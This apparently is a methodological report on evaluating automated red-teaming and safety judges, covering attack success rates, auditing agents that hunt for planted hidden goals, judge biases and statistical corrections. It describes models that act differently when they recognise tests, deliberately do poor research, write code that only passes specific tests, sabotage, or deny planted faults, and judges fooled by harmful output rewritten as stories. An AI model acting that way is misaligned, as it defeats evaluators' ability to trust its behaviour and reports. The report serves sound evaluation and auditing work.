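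Petri 2.0 has a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and its developers also rewrote many seeds. On Claude models, the two changes together cut the rate at which targets mentioned being in a test by a median of 47.3 percent. This figure counts only suspicions that a model puts into words. The changes also made opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some targets apparently missed them. Anthropic noticed this because several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. A team should therefore record whether the target came across the opportunity, or it may mistake inattention for good behaviour.

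Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* notes that Claude models misbehave more when they recognise tests less, but that some other models then show less concerning behaviour. One possible explanation is that a model treats an artificial scenario as a story and plays its part. In Anthropic's whistleblowing tests, models sometimes tried to expose a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, although the files stated that the water was harmless. The measured failure rate can therefore be too high as well as too low.

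### What an 85 percent success rate establishes

Dreadnode's 85 percent success rate against Llama Scout apparently counts 152 refusals as successes. Counting them as failures lowers the rate to 62.5 percent. Even that figure is hard to interpret, because Dheekonda and colleagues measured success per attack, not per goal. They ran 674 attacks on 68 goals, about ten attacks and 114 trials per goal. If nine attacks on a goal fail and the tenth succeeds, the success rate is 10 percent by attack but 100 percent by goal.

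The paper's success rates for the three attack methods are 96, 100 and 100 percent, so no weighted average of them can be as low as 85 percent. The three rates may count goals, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

An attacker's success rate also depends on how many tries it gets. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), an automated attacker's success rate in a simulated customer-management system was about 37 percent after one round, over 85 percent within three and nearly 100 percent after ten. Three independent tries, each with a 37 percent chance of success, would succeed at least once only about 75 percent of the time, so the attacker apparently also improved from one round to the next.

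The case study also covered only two of the platform's 15 goal categories and three of its many attack methods. Llama Scout is a mid-size open model from April 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

The "three hours" covers the whole run, including scoring and the operator's review of the results. Spending five minutes on each of the 573 findings would take almost 48 hours, so nobody could have checked them all carefully in three hours. The findings also differ greatly in importance. A ransomware program and a job advertisement with gendered language both scored the maximum of 1.0, because the score measures how fully the target complied, not how much harm would follow.

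The case study shows that Llama Scout can produce some seriously harmful material under repeated attack, which a few confirmed transcripts would be enough to establish. The study doesn't show how often the model would fail in use, or that the agent is better than a human team.

### Distinct faults, coverage and novelty

Counting distinct faults avoids some of the problems with a success rate. Dreadnode's 573 findings can't all be distinct in any useful sense, since there are more than eight per goal. But a count of distinct faults depends on the rule for merging duplicates, and an automated attacker can produce rewordings much faster than anyone can merge them.

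Another approach is to build variety into the search. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, required their attacker to keep its prompts diverse and to find something in each of six categories, such as leaking data or misusing tools. They define coverage as

coverage = categories with at least one prompt scoring above the threshold / all categories

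A single high score is enough to cover a category, so full coverage of the six categories may mean six faults, six hundred, or none. Suppose the target has no faults, the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless replies, and the attacker sends 500 prompts in each category. The chance of at least one false alarm in a given category is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3 percent, and the chance that all six will look covered is 96 percent. Someone therefore has to confirm the findings before calculating coverage. Wei and colleagues count only validated vulnerabilities in their headline total. Coverage also misses faults outside the categories.

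Wei and colleagues report 12 novel attack patterns, but whether an attack counts as novel depends on what it is compared with and how. If a team compares wording, an old trick in a new language looks new. If it compares findings with its own records and those records are poor, it will often count known attacks as new. A stricter test is to fix the known fault and see whether the supposedly new attack still works. If it doesn't, it probably exploited the same weakness.

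### Comparisons with people

A fair comparison of human and automated attackers would give both the same targets, the same time or money, and the same scoring. Wei and colleagues come fairly close. With the same number of queries, their system found 47 vulnerabilities in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and human experts found 12. But equal queries don't mean equal time. A program can generate and discard many candidates before sending one, while a person may need an hour to think of a good question. A set of fixed attack templates also found more than the experts did, with 18, so the conditions may not have suited the way experts work.

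Dheekonda and colleagues cite a larger study, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* by Mulla and others, as a reason to automate. It covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 participants in 30 challenges. Automated approaches had a success rate of 69.5 percent, compared with 47.6 percent for manual ones. This gap is hard to interpret without knowing who chose to automate and on which challenges. If the most skilled participants wrote programs, their skill could explain part of the gap. Dheekonda and colleagues don't discuss this, or whether both groups had equal time.

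Anthropic's timings for Anvil don't settle the matter either, because the human and Anvil timings come from different tests. Dheekonda himself thinks skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, at social engineering that depends on context, and on new kinds of target that few people have attacked.

Scoring is easier when the testers plant the fault themselves, because they know exactly what there is to find. Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four human teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded. In 2025, Anthropic then gave the same task to an AI agent.

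### How many planted faults auditing agents find

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes tests of three agents on models with planted faults.

| Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Discover the hidden goal | 13% of single runs; 42% after pooling many runs |
| Evaluation builder | Write a test that separates models with a given behaviour from models without it | 88% of runs |
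| Red-teaming agent | Find unspecified behaviours through many conversations | 7 of 10 behaviours |

The investigator often fixated on an early hypothesis. Pooling helped because the runs began with different guesses and an outer agent combined their findings. If the runs were independent and the outer agent always recognised the right answer, four runs would succeed 43 percent of the time and ten runs 75 percent. If the pool contained more than four runs, either the runs tended to make the same mistakes or the outer agent sometimes rejected the right answer. The researchers had used this puzzle while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on a new one.

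The red-teaming agent found seven of the ten planted behaviours, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 40 to 89 percent for its success rate. The result also depended on people, who had to review many suspicious transcripts to find the real problems. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports that the agents struggled with a model that deliberately did poor research and with one that wrote code to pass specific tests without solving the problem. A commenter on the researchers' post points out that these are among the more dangerous of the planted behaviours. Ten behaviours are too few to show that agents struggle more with dangerous ones, but the pattern is plausible because deliberately poor work looks much like ordinary incompetence.

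*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. A different agent identified the behaviour in about 37 percent of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in more than 50 percent with the best tools. Success varied widely between behaviours. The agent easily found flattery, which appeared in nearly every reply, but in one group of models it never found a subtle bias against AI regulation without extra tools. Pooling runs can't help there, because no single run has any chance of success.

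The agent could also submit up to ten guesses per run, and one correct guess counted as success, so the result doesn't show how many false leads a person would have to follow. Measuring that requires some models with no planted fault. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two such models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the harmless ones. This is encouraging, but the saboteurs weren't trying to hide, and because there were only three, the true detection rate could be as low as 44 percent.

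Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones for several reasons. Someone has to think of a fault before planting it, so the test leaves out faults nobody has thought of. The researchers also need to confirm that the fault is there, and a fault that shows up reliably in their checks will tend to show up for an auditor too. Training a fault into a model can also leave traces. One AuditBench model gave excessive praise only to Anthropic researchers. When the agent had it write messages in the user's role, the model produced ones such as "I am a researcher from Anthropic", which revealed the group it favored.

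How researchers plant a fault can affect how easy it is to find as much as which fault they plant. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on invented documents about a behaviour were much easier to audit than models trained on examples of it. Some planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones, because researchers train the model to deny them. A detection rate measured on planted faults is therefore reliable only for similar faults.

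### A parallel run

Before dropping its human attackers, a team can run both methods on the same planted faults. Suppose someone outside both groups plants 20 faults, and the automated attacker finds 14, or 70 percent. The Wilson interval, a standard margin of error that works reasonably well for small samples, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where *p* is the share found, *n* is the number of faults and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 20, this gives 0.668 ± 0.187, or about 48 to 85 percent. The attacker might find nearly all faults of this kind or miss half of them. With 56 found out of 80, the interval would narrow to 59 to 79 percent.

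Suppose the human team finds 12 of the same 20.

| | People found it | People missed it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Automated attacker found it | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Automated attacker missed it | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 20 |

Only the eight faults that one method found and the other missed can show which method is better. The automated attacker found five of them and people found three. Eight tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 73 percent of the time, so the team has no good evidence that the automated attacker is better. Together the two methods found 17 faults, and the team would have missed three of those without people. If all three needed, say, a long and patient conversation, the team could keep people for such conversations and automate the rest of the work.

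The comparison is fair only if both sides have the same budget, including the time people spend reviewing the automated findings. The team should also stop adjusting the automated attacker before the run, hide the number of planted faults from both sides, and include some clean copies of the target to count false alarms. One person should score all the findings without knowing which side made them. Both sides will probably find some natural faults too. The team should record these separately because they may be harder to find than the planted ones, and because the number found by both sides allows the same two-team estimate of unseen faults as before.

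## Testing the automated judge against human labels

One person scores all the findings in the parallel run, but a full automated run produces too many outputs for that. The team therefore relies on an automated judge and has to find out how often it is wrong, and in which direction. Teams usually do this by having people label a sample of outputs and comparing those labels with the judge's verdicts. The result depends heavily on which outputs are sampled and how good the labels are, so the same judge can look excellent in one study and nearly useless in another.

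### How a judge reaches a verdict

A language-model judge is an ordinary language model with instructions. *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, in Google's Chrome for Developers documentation, lists its parts as a model, its settings, a system prompt (standing instructions) and a grading prompt. The grading prompt usually contains the criterion, the request, the target model's output and an instruction to give a verdict in a fixed form, such as "safe" or "unsafe". The model writes its answer one token at a time, often after some reasoning, and a program extracts the verdict.

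A judge's verdict doesn't necessarily follow from the criterion it was given. If a judge scores an answer on several points and then gives an overall verdict, the scores should predict the verdict. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) found that for many widely used judges they often don't. One judge's scores left more than 90 percent of the variation in its verdicts unexplained. A judge's stated reasons are therefore weak evidence of how it decides, so a team has to test the verdicts directly.

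*Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem et al., 2026) found that judges apply a rule more leniently when it is one of many. In one example, a chatbot told a user that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged this a violation when given only the rule on regulated advice, but not when given the whole ruleset containing that rule. Every model tested became less consistent as the ruleset grew. Structured reasoning prompts didn't reliably help, but further training and clearer rules did. A team that validates its judge on one rule at a time and then gives it the full policy will probably miss more failures than the validation suggests.

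Verdicts can also change even when the prompt stays the same. Scale AI's *Smoothing Out LLM Variance* reports that the results of an identical test, graded by language models, varied by as much as 10 to 15 percent from day to day. One cause is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts over 95 percent of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70 percent at temperature 1.

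### Known biases and their size

A judge can repeat its verdicts almost perfectly and still be biased. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026. To measure order bias, they showed each judge pairs of answers in both orders and calculated how far one position's share of wins was from half. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen was one of the most repeatable judges, yet it chose the same position about 69 percent of the time. Newer models can have this bias too; GPT-5.4 had a gap of 0.083. Order bias affects pipelines that ask which of two replies is more harmful, but not those that grade each reply separately.

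Studies disagree on whether judges prefer longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the judge's preference (under 0.011 for every judge). *Judging the Judges* (Soumik) tested five judges on pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. On a scale where 0 means no preference, the results ranged from +0.44, a marked preference for the longer answer, to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, a slight preference for the shorter one. Ordinary pairs differ in many ways besides length, which may hide a preference that appears when little else changes. Because judges differ in which length they prefer, no single correction for length would suit them all.

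Soumik found a larger bias towards style, mostly a preference for headings and bullet points over plain prose. The bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 across judges. In the original version of the paper, from April 2026, the range was 0.76 to 0.92. The later version uses a larger dataset with the style pairs in both orders, which may explain the change.

Those studies mostly covered judgments of which answer was better. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested safety judges more directly in *Know Thy Judge*. They took 100 model outputs, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bullet list, in a formal news tone and as a story. A person then labelled the rewritten outputs without seeing the judges' original labels. These new labels matched the earlier human labels at least 99 percent of the time, so the rewriting had barely changed how harmful the outputs were. Four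 judges then graded the original and rewritten outputs.

| Judge | Failures missed, original | Failures missed, as a story | Harmless flagged, original | Harmless flagged, as a story |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Storytelling raised the HarmBench classifier's false negative rate (the share of harmful outputs it missed) by 0.24, from 6 of 50 to 18 of 50. ShieldGemma's rose by 0.20. WildGuard's rose by 0.10 according to the paper's table, or 0.12 according to its text. Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter. Bullet points made all four judges slightly more accurate. A target model that tends to answer in stories could therefore look safer than one that writes lists, even if both give the same information.

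A judge can do well on ordinary outputs and still fail on unusual ones. WildGuard was the most accurate of the four judges on the original outputs, but it missed all 50 harmful ones after Eiras and colleagues altered them to fool the judges.

Judges may also overrate their own outputs or those of related models. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's October 2026 guidance lists this among the known biases. The size of this bias is hard to establish from a judge's preferences alone, because its own answers may simply be better. Human labels help because evaluators can use them to compare how often the judge misses failures by different models. If it misses 10 percent of the failures by other companies' models and 25 percent of those by models in its own family, it will make those related models look safer than they are, whatever the reason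 for the difference.

A judge is probably also less reliable on tasks that it couldn't do itself. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on 350 items from JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The weakest judges chose correctly about 65 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent, and the best reached 96 percent. The same judges all scored between 79 and 85 percent on MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. The study didn't check whether each judge could solve each item, so the link to ability is an inference. A red team that asks a judge whether malicious code would run faces the same difficulty.

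A lenient judge can have high overall accuracy and still miss most errors. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, tested how well fourteen models graded feedback on 366 faulty Python programs from high schools. The models recognised more than 96 percent of the correct feedback but caught less than 25 percent of the incorrect feedback. If 90 percent of the feedback were correct, a judge with those rates would be right about 89 percent of the time while missing three quarters of the incorrect feedback.

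Giving the judge a reference answer can make its task easier. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), the judge compared each response with a summary of the expected unsafe answer, and agreed with one annotator on 95 of 100 examples and with another on 96. But many red-teaming requests have no single expected answer.

### Near-chance accuracy on contested outputs

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic recent result and argues that researchers validate judges on outputs unlike those that red-teaming produces. Attacks can distort a model's text, each target model has its own way of writing, and some subjects are harder to judge than others. Subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

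The researchers used several attack methods to try to get four open models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, to comply with 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set. A judge based on StrongREJECT, the rubric described earlier, graded the outputs. People then labelled only the outputs that this judge had graded as harmful, because nearly all the others would have been obvious refusals. They rated each output from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 (partial compliance) or more counted as harmful. An output that tried to help with the request could count as harmful even if its information was wrong.

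The paper's figures for its dataset are inconsistent. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and paid for another 4,272 labels, which makes 6,642, so the figure of 6,442 in one passage must be a slip. They report 1,437 harmful outputs and 5,205 harmless ones, or 22 percent harmful and 78 percent harmless, but the paper prints the reverse. The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped, because the paper also states that labels became less common from 1 to 5. If so, people considered nearly four fifths of the labelled outputs harmless, although the StrongREJECT judge had called all of them harmful.

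For the main test, the researchers drew a set of 2,746 outputs, half harmful and half harmless for each pairing of attack and target model. Four other judges then graded the outputs: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. Their accuracy averaged 57 percent according to the text, or 53 percent according to a figure caption. Guessing would give 50 percent.

Accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the subject. Without an attack, the HarmBench classifier was right on only 45 percent of outputs from Llama 3.1 8B but 58 percent of those from a larger Gemma model. These effects also interacted, so a team couldn't measure an attack's effect on accuracy for one model and assume it would be the same for another.

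Changing the cutoff wouldn't solve the problem, because JailJudge's scores for harmful and harmless outputs overlap too much for any cutoff to separate them. The study measured how often JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful output higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For Llama 3.1 8B, this ranged from 48 to 64 percent depending on the attack, while random scores would give 50 percent.

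Mistakes in the human labels can't explain such poor results either. The researchers reviewed 90 of the paid labels and agreed with 95 percent of them. If a random 5 percent of all the labels were wrong, a perfect judge would still have scored about 90 percent on the balanced set.

But the paper's results don't support its conclusion that safety judges in general perform only slightly better than a coin toss. Its sample includes only outputs that the StrongREJECT judge flagged, so it has few of the plain refusals that most judges handle easily, and every harmless output in it had already misled a judge. The four judges' near-chance accuracy on these contested cases doesn't show how they would do on everything a pipeline produces.

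*A Coin Flip for Safety* also proposes a benchmark of the 41 requests on which judges agreed best with people, which raises average accuracy to 70 percent. This would make results more consistent but would leave out the requests where judges most need checking.

### How other studies find high agreement

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3, one of the four judges in that test, agreed with human raters on 94.8 percent of 97 items. In *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the majority label from three annotators on 91.7 percent of 375 randomly chosen outputs.

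A judge can have high overall accuracy and still do little better than chance on contested outputs. Suppose that it is right on 98 percent of 900 easy outputs but on only 55 percent of 100 contested ones. Its overall accuracy is then 93.7 percent. The contested outputs may include most of the failures, as they did in Wan and colleagues' comparison of eight judges.

Some of the gap may also come from different criteria. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), the annotators followed the same guidelines as the judge, and their agreement with it on whether responses were safe or unsafe had kappas of 0.81 to 0.84 in three Indian languages. This shows that people and the judge applied the guidelines similarly, but not whether the guidelines were good. The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* had their own criteria, and a classifier that requires usable instructions will disagree with a person who counts partial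 compliance as harmful. That disagreement is still an error for a team that wants to apply the person's criterion.

A high agreement rate can also hide which way a judge errs. All five of Llama Guard's errors in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* were false alarms, so it overstated how often attacks succeeded. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 93 percent of 200 outputs, but 13 of its 14 errors were missed failures.

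Published error rates can use the wrong denominator too. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that its judge agreed with experts on 234 of 270 responses, with a false positive rate of 3.7 percent and a false negative rate of 9.6 percent. Both rates were calculated by dividing by all 270 responses. Based on the paper's other figures, dividing false positives by the number of harmless responses and false negatives by the number of harmful responses gives about 13 percent for each.

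Kappa helps reveal when a judge agrees with people mainly because one answer is very common. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts who had not seen the judge's predictions assessed replies to people seeking mental health support. The judge agreed with the experts 78 to 87 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Most of the replies were harmful, and the published figures imply that the judge wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless ones.

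Kappa and percent agreement are comparable only when they are calculated on the same items. Norman and colleagues warn that 85 percent agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. With two equally common answers, 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The study excludes pairs that people called a tie from its agreement figure but apparently includes them in kappa, so correcting for chance agreement doesn't explain the whole difference between the two figures.

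### When the human labels are wrong too

All these comparisons treat the human label as the truth. Suppose a person labels 90 percent of outputs correctly and a judge grades 95 percent correctly, and their errors are independent. On a yes-or-no question they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

The judge is more accurate than the human labeler, but it appears to be right only 86 percent of the time when scored against the human's labels. Even a perfect judge would score only 90 percent, because 10 percent of those labels are wrong.

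A judge that makes the same mistakes as the person scores higher. The table shows this for 100 outputs, 10 of which the person labelled wrongly.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Errors shared with the person | Agreement with the person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Perfect | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| Good, with independent errors | 95 | 0.5 on average | 86% |
| Weaker, with some shared errors | 90 | 5 | 90% |
| Copies the person exactly | 90 | 10 | 100% |

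A team that picked the judge with the highest agreement with human labels would choose one that copied every human error over one that made no errors. The judge and the human labelers are likely to share errors if the judge learned from the same people's labels, if a confident tone misleads both, or if the labelers saw the judge's verdict before deciding.

Agreement between human annotators gives a rough idea of how accurate their labels are. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had six annotators label 90 responses, with two annotators per response. The annotators agreed with each other 88.9 percent of the time and with the judge 86.7 percent of the time. If all errors were independent and the annotators were equally accurate, each annotator would be right about 94 percent of the time and the judge about 92 percent. But if the same responses confused both annotators, the annotators were less accurate than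 that, and we can't tell from these two percentages whether this happened.

A judge that agrees with people as well as they agree with each other isn't necessarily as good as a person. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports this kind of agreement for two judges and three annotators on 80 samples. The judges may have been more accurate than the annotators, or they may have shared more of the annotators' mistakes.

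Label errors distort a judge's measured sensitivity most when failures are rare. Suppose 40 of 1,000 outputs are failures, and a careful person catches 38 of them but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the 960 harmless ones, which is about 19. That makes 57 outputs labeled as failures. A perfect judge flags the 40 real failures, but only 38 of those are among the 57, so its measured sensitivity is 38/57, or 67 percent. It appears to miss a third of the failures, even though the person labeled 98 percent of the outputs correctly.

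Teams often try to fix their labels by asking an expert to settle the cases where the human labeler and the judge disagree. On a yes-or-no question, any label the expert changes will match the judge's. This corrects real mistakes, but it can raise the judge's score and never lower it, because nobody rechecks the mistakes that the labeler and the judge share. The expert should also review a random sample of the cases where the two agree, without knowing which cases were agreements and which were disagreements.

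### A validation procedure

The team should take its sample from the outputs the judge will actually grade, with the same target models, attacks, subjects and languages. Accuracy published for another dataset can't replace this test, nor can accuracy on a balanced set if real failures are rare. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) gives an example from MagicSchool, a company that makes AI products for teachers and students. Before the company improved its judges, only 0.6 percent of their flags were real failures. A judge with 95 percent sensitivity and specificity would be right in 95 percent of its flags on a balanced test set, but in only 0.6 percent if about 3 outputs in 10,000 were failures. The improvements raised MagicSchool's figure to 49 percent, and the judges still caught every example in a synthetic set of extreme failures. That result doesn't show how many milder failures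 they miss.

The sample must include outputs that the judge passed, since those are the only place to find the failures it missed. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* did this by drawing 100 outputs that the judge had called unsafe and 100 that it had called safe. People agreed with 99 of the unsafe verdicts but found 13 failures among the outputs called safe. The paper concludes that its harm rates are mild underestimates. That depends on how many outputs the judge passes in the full test. If it flags 10 percent and passes 90 percent, the true failure rate is

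0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.13 = 0.216

or more than double the reported rate. The judge caught 88 percent of the failures in the sample of 200, but in that full test it would catch only 46 percent. A team that samples flagged and passed outputs separately must therefore weight the results by how common each group is.

The team needs to label a large sample of the outputs that the judge passed. In the example at the start of the report, the judge passed 916 of 1,000 outputs and missed 4 failures. A random sample of 200 of the 916 would have a 37 percent chance of including none of the four, and the judge would then seem to have caught everything. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* suggests having experts label 30 to 50 samples and explain each label. That is enough to find faults in a judge's prompt, but not to measure the judge's error rates. If 10 of 50 samples are failures and the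 judge catches 9, the 95 percent interval for its sensitivity runs from about 60 to 98 percent. The team also needs new labels to measure how well the final judge works, because it adjusted the judge to fit the labels it used to improve the prompt.

Labellers should work without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the target model, as they did in *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks*. Chrome for Developers recommends a shortcut in which a language model writes the labels and the reasons for them, and experts then correct both. This saves time, but experts will probably accept some of the model's mistakes, and mistakes that the labels share with the judge inflate the agreement between them. The shortcut is therefore a poor way to test a judge, though it is reasonable for producing examples for a prompt.

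Human labelers also need to see everything that bears on the criterion, even if the judge doesn't see it all. ITmedia's *AIエージェントの行動が「適切か暴走か」をどう見極める？*, a Japanese report on lessons that Google published on October 16, 2026, describes a test of a coding agent with 11 prompts. The judge read only the agent's final answers and failed three runs that had in fact met the criterion. An agent might check a command before running it but not mention the check in its answer. People who read only the final answers would have made the same mistakes, so their labels would have matched the judge's.

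The team should count missing verdicts separately. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, the judge returned an empty label for 5 percent of 6,920 responses. The paper counted these as "false", meaning that the response didn't match the expected unsafe answer, which can only lower the measured rate of unsafe answers. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* reports that about 9.7 percent of the judges' outputs in the feedback study were malformed or missing. Dropping such cases would also distort the rate if judges tend to fail on long or disturbing outputs.

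The report on the judge should give the four counts (failures caught, failures missed, false alarms and correct passes) for each target model and each subject. An overall figure would hide uneven errors like those that made two equally unsafe models look different in Chouldechova and colleagues' example. Error rates estimated from small groups have wide confidence intervals, so a team that can afford only a few hundred labels should concentrate them on the comparisons it intends to publish.

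The team should also run the judge several times on the same outputs. According to Lagonsin, Google's guidance treats large differences between runs as a sign that the rubric is ambiguous. It also recommends agreement measures that correct for chance, and a separate judge for each criterion. Liao and colleagues' results on long rulesets support using separate judges.

The team should test the judge again after any change to its model, prompt, settings or the program that reads its verdicts. Much of this retesting takes little work, because the human labels remain valid as long as the criterion stays the same. The team can run the new version on the old sample and read the outputs whose verdicts changed. A new target model or kind of attack requires new labels, since the old ones can't show how the judge handles a style of writing that isn't in the old sample. Some providers update a model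 without changing its name, so the team should also rerun the labelled sample on a schedule, even when it has changed nothing.

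## Correcting a measured rate for the judge's errors

Once a team knows how often its judge errs, it can estimate the true failure rate from the measured one. But when failures are rare, a small mistake in the judge's estimated error rates can make the corrected figure useless, and counting failures in a human-labelled sample often gives a more precise estimate.

### Why rare failures are hard to measure

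The measured rate combines the real failures that the judge catches with its false alarms. With θ for the true failure rate, the formula from the start of the report is

measured rate = sensitivity × θ + false positive rate × (1 − θ)

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 percent, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. Among 10,000 outputs, the judge flags 90 of the 100 failures and 495 of the 9,900 harmless outputs. The measured rate is 585 in 10,000, or 5.85 percent, and about 85 percent of the flagged outputs are harmless.

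The same equation can also take the form

measured rate = false positive rate + J × θ

where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Statisticians call this Youden's J, and here it is 0.85. A model that never failed would still get a measured rate of 5 percent. If developers halved the true rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, the measured rate would fall only from 5.85 to about 5.43 percent, so a team that watched the raw rate might conclude that a successful fix had done almost nothing.

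### Working backwards

Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

θ = (measured rate − false positive rate) / J

In the example this is (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85, or exactly 1 percent.

In practice, a team has only estimates of the judge's error rates. If it estimated the specificity at 96 percent instead of 95, the corrected rate would be 2.2 percent, more than double the true rate, and an estimate of 94 percent would give −0.2 percent, which is impossible. An error in the sensitivity has much less effect here. An estimate of 80 percent instead of 90 would give a corrected rate of 1.1 percent. When failures are rare, the correction subtracts the false positive rate from a measured rate of nearly the same size, so the accuracy of the result depends almost entirely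 on the estimate of the false positive rate.

### Intervals that include the calibration labels

A margin of error for the corrected rate has to include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates as well as the usual sampling error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the following formula:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / J²

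Here *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of outputs in the test, *s* is the sensitivity and *c* is the specificity. The calibration set, which both people and the judge have labelled, contains *m*₀ harmless outputs and *m*₁ failures. (Their published interval also includes small adjustments for small samples.)

Running more tests shrinks only the first term in the brackets. An automated pipeline can make that term negligible, but the rest depends on how many labels people have supplied. The table applies the formula to the 1 percent example, assuming unlimited test outputs and 100 labelled failures.

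| Method | Human labels | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rogan-Gladen | 100 harmless outputs | ±5.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1,000 harmless outputs | ±1.6 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 10,000 harmless outputs | ±0.5 |
| Count the failures, ignore the judge | 1,000 random outputs | ±0.6 |

With 100 labelled harmless outputs, the true rate could be between zero and about 6 percent, a range that still includes the uncorrected 5.85 percent. With 1,000, the range narrows to between zero and 2.6 percent. But a team could get a margin as narrow as the one from 1,000 labels without using the judge, by having people label about 150 randomly chosen outputs and counting the failures. The correction removes the judge's bias on average, but at this failure rate it uses human labels very inefficiently.

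Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than a human count that uses the same number of labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85 percent. At that minimum, the correction does better only when about half the outputs are failures. With both at 95 percent, it does better when the true failure rate is between about 6 and 94 percent. They also tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat a human count. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

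Even so, a wide corrected interval is better than a narrow wrong one. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that correctly labeled 90 percent of one kind of output and 70 percent of the other, with 1,000 test outputs and 200 calibration labels. The usual interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's errors happened to cancel. The corrected interval contained it about 95 percent of the time, as intended. On Chatbot Arena, the corrected intervals were also reliable, but at 18 to 27 percentage points, they were too wide to separate models of similar quality.

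A team can get somewhat narrower intervals by choosing which outputs to label. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten harmful and ten harmless outputs, then labelling more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. When failures are rare, this means labelling mostly harmless outputs.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, starts from the human count and uses the judge only to adjust for luck in which outputs people happened to label. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, describe an improved version. For a failure rate, it works as follows:

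1. People label a random sample of the target model's outputs, and the team calculates the failure rate in that sample.
2. The judge grades the same sample, along with a much larger set of unlabelled outputs from the same test.
3. The team subtracts the judge's rate on the labelled sample from its rate on the unlabelled set. The judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both, so any difference comes from chance.
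4. The team multiplies this difference by a weight, λ, and adds the result to the human rate.

As a formula:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled outputs − judge's rate on labelled outputs)

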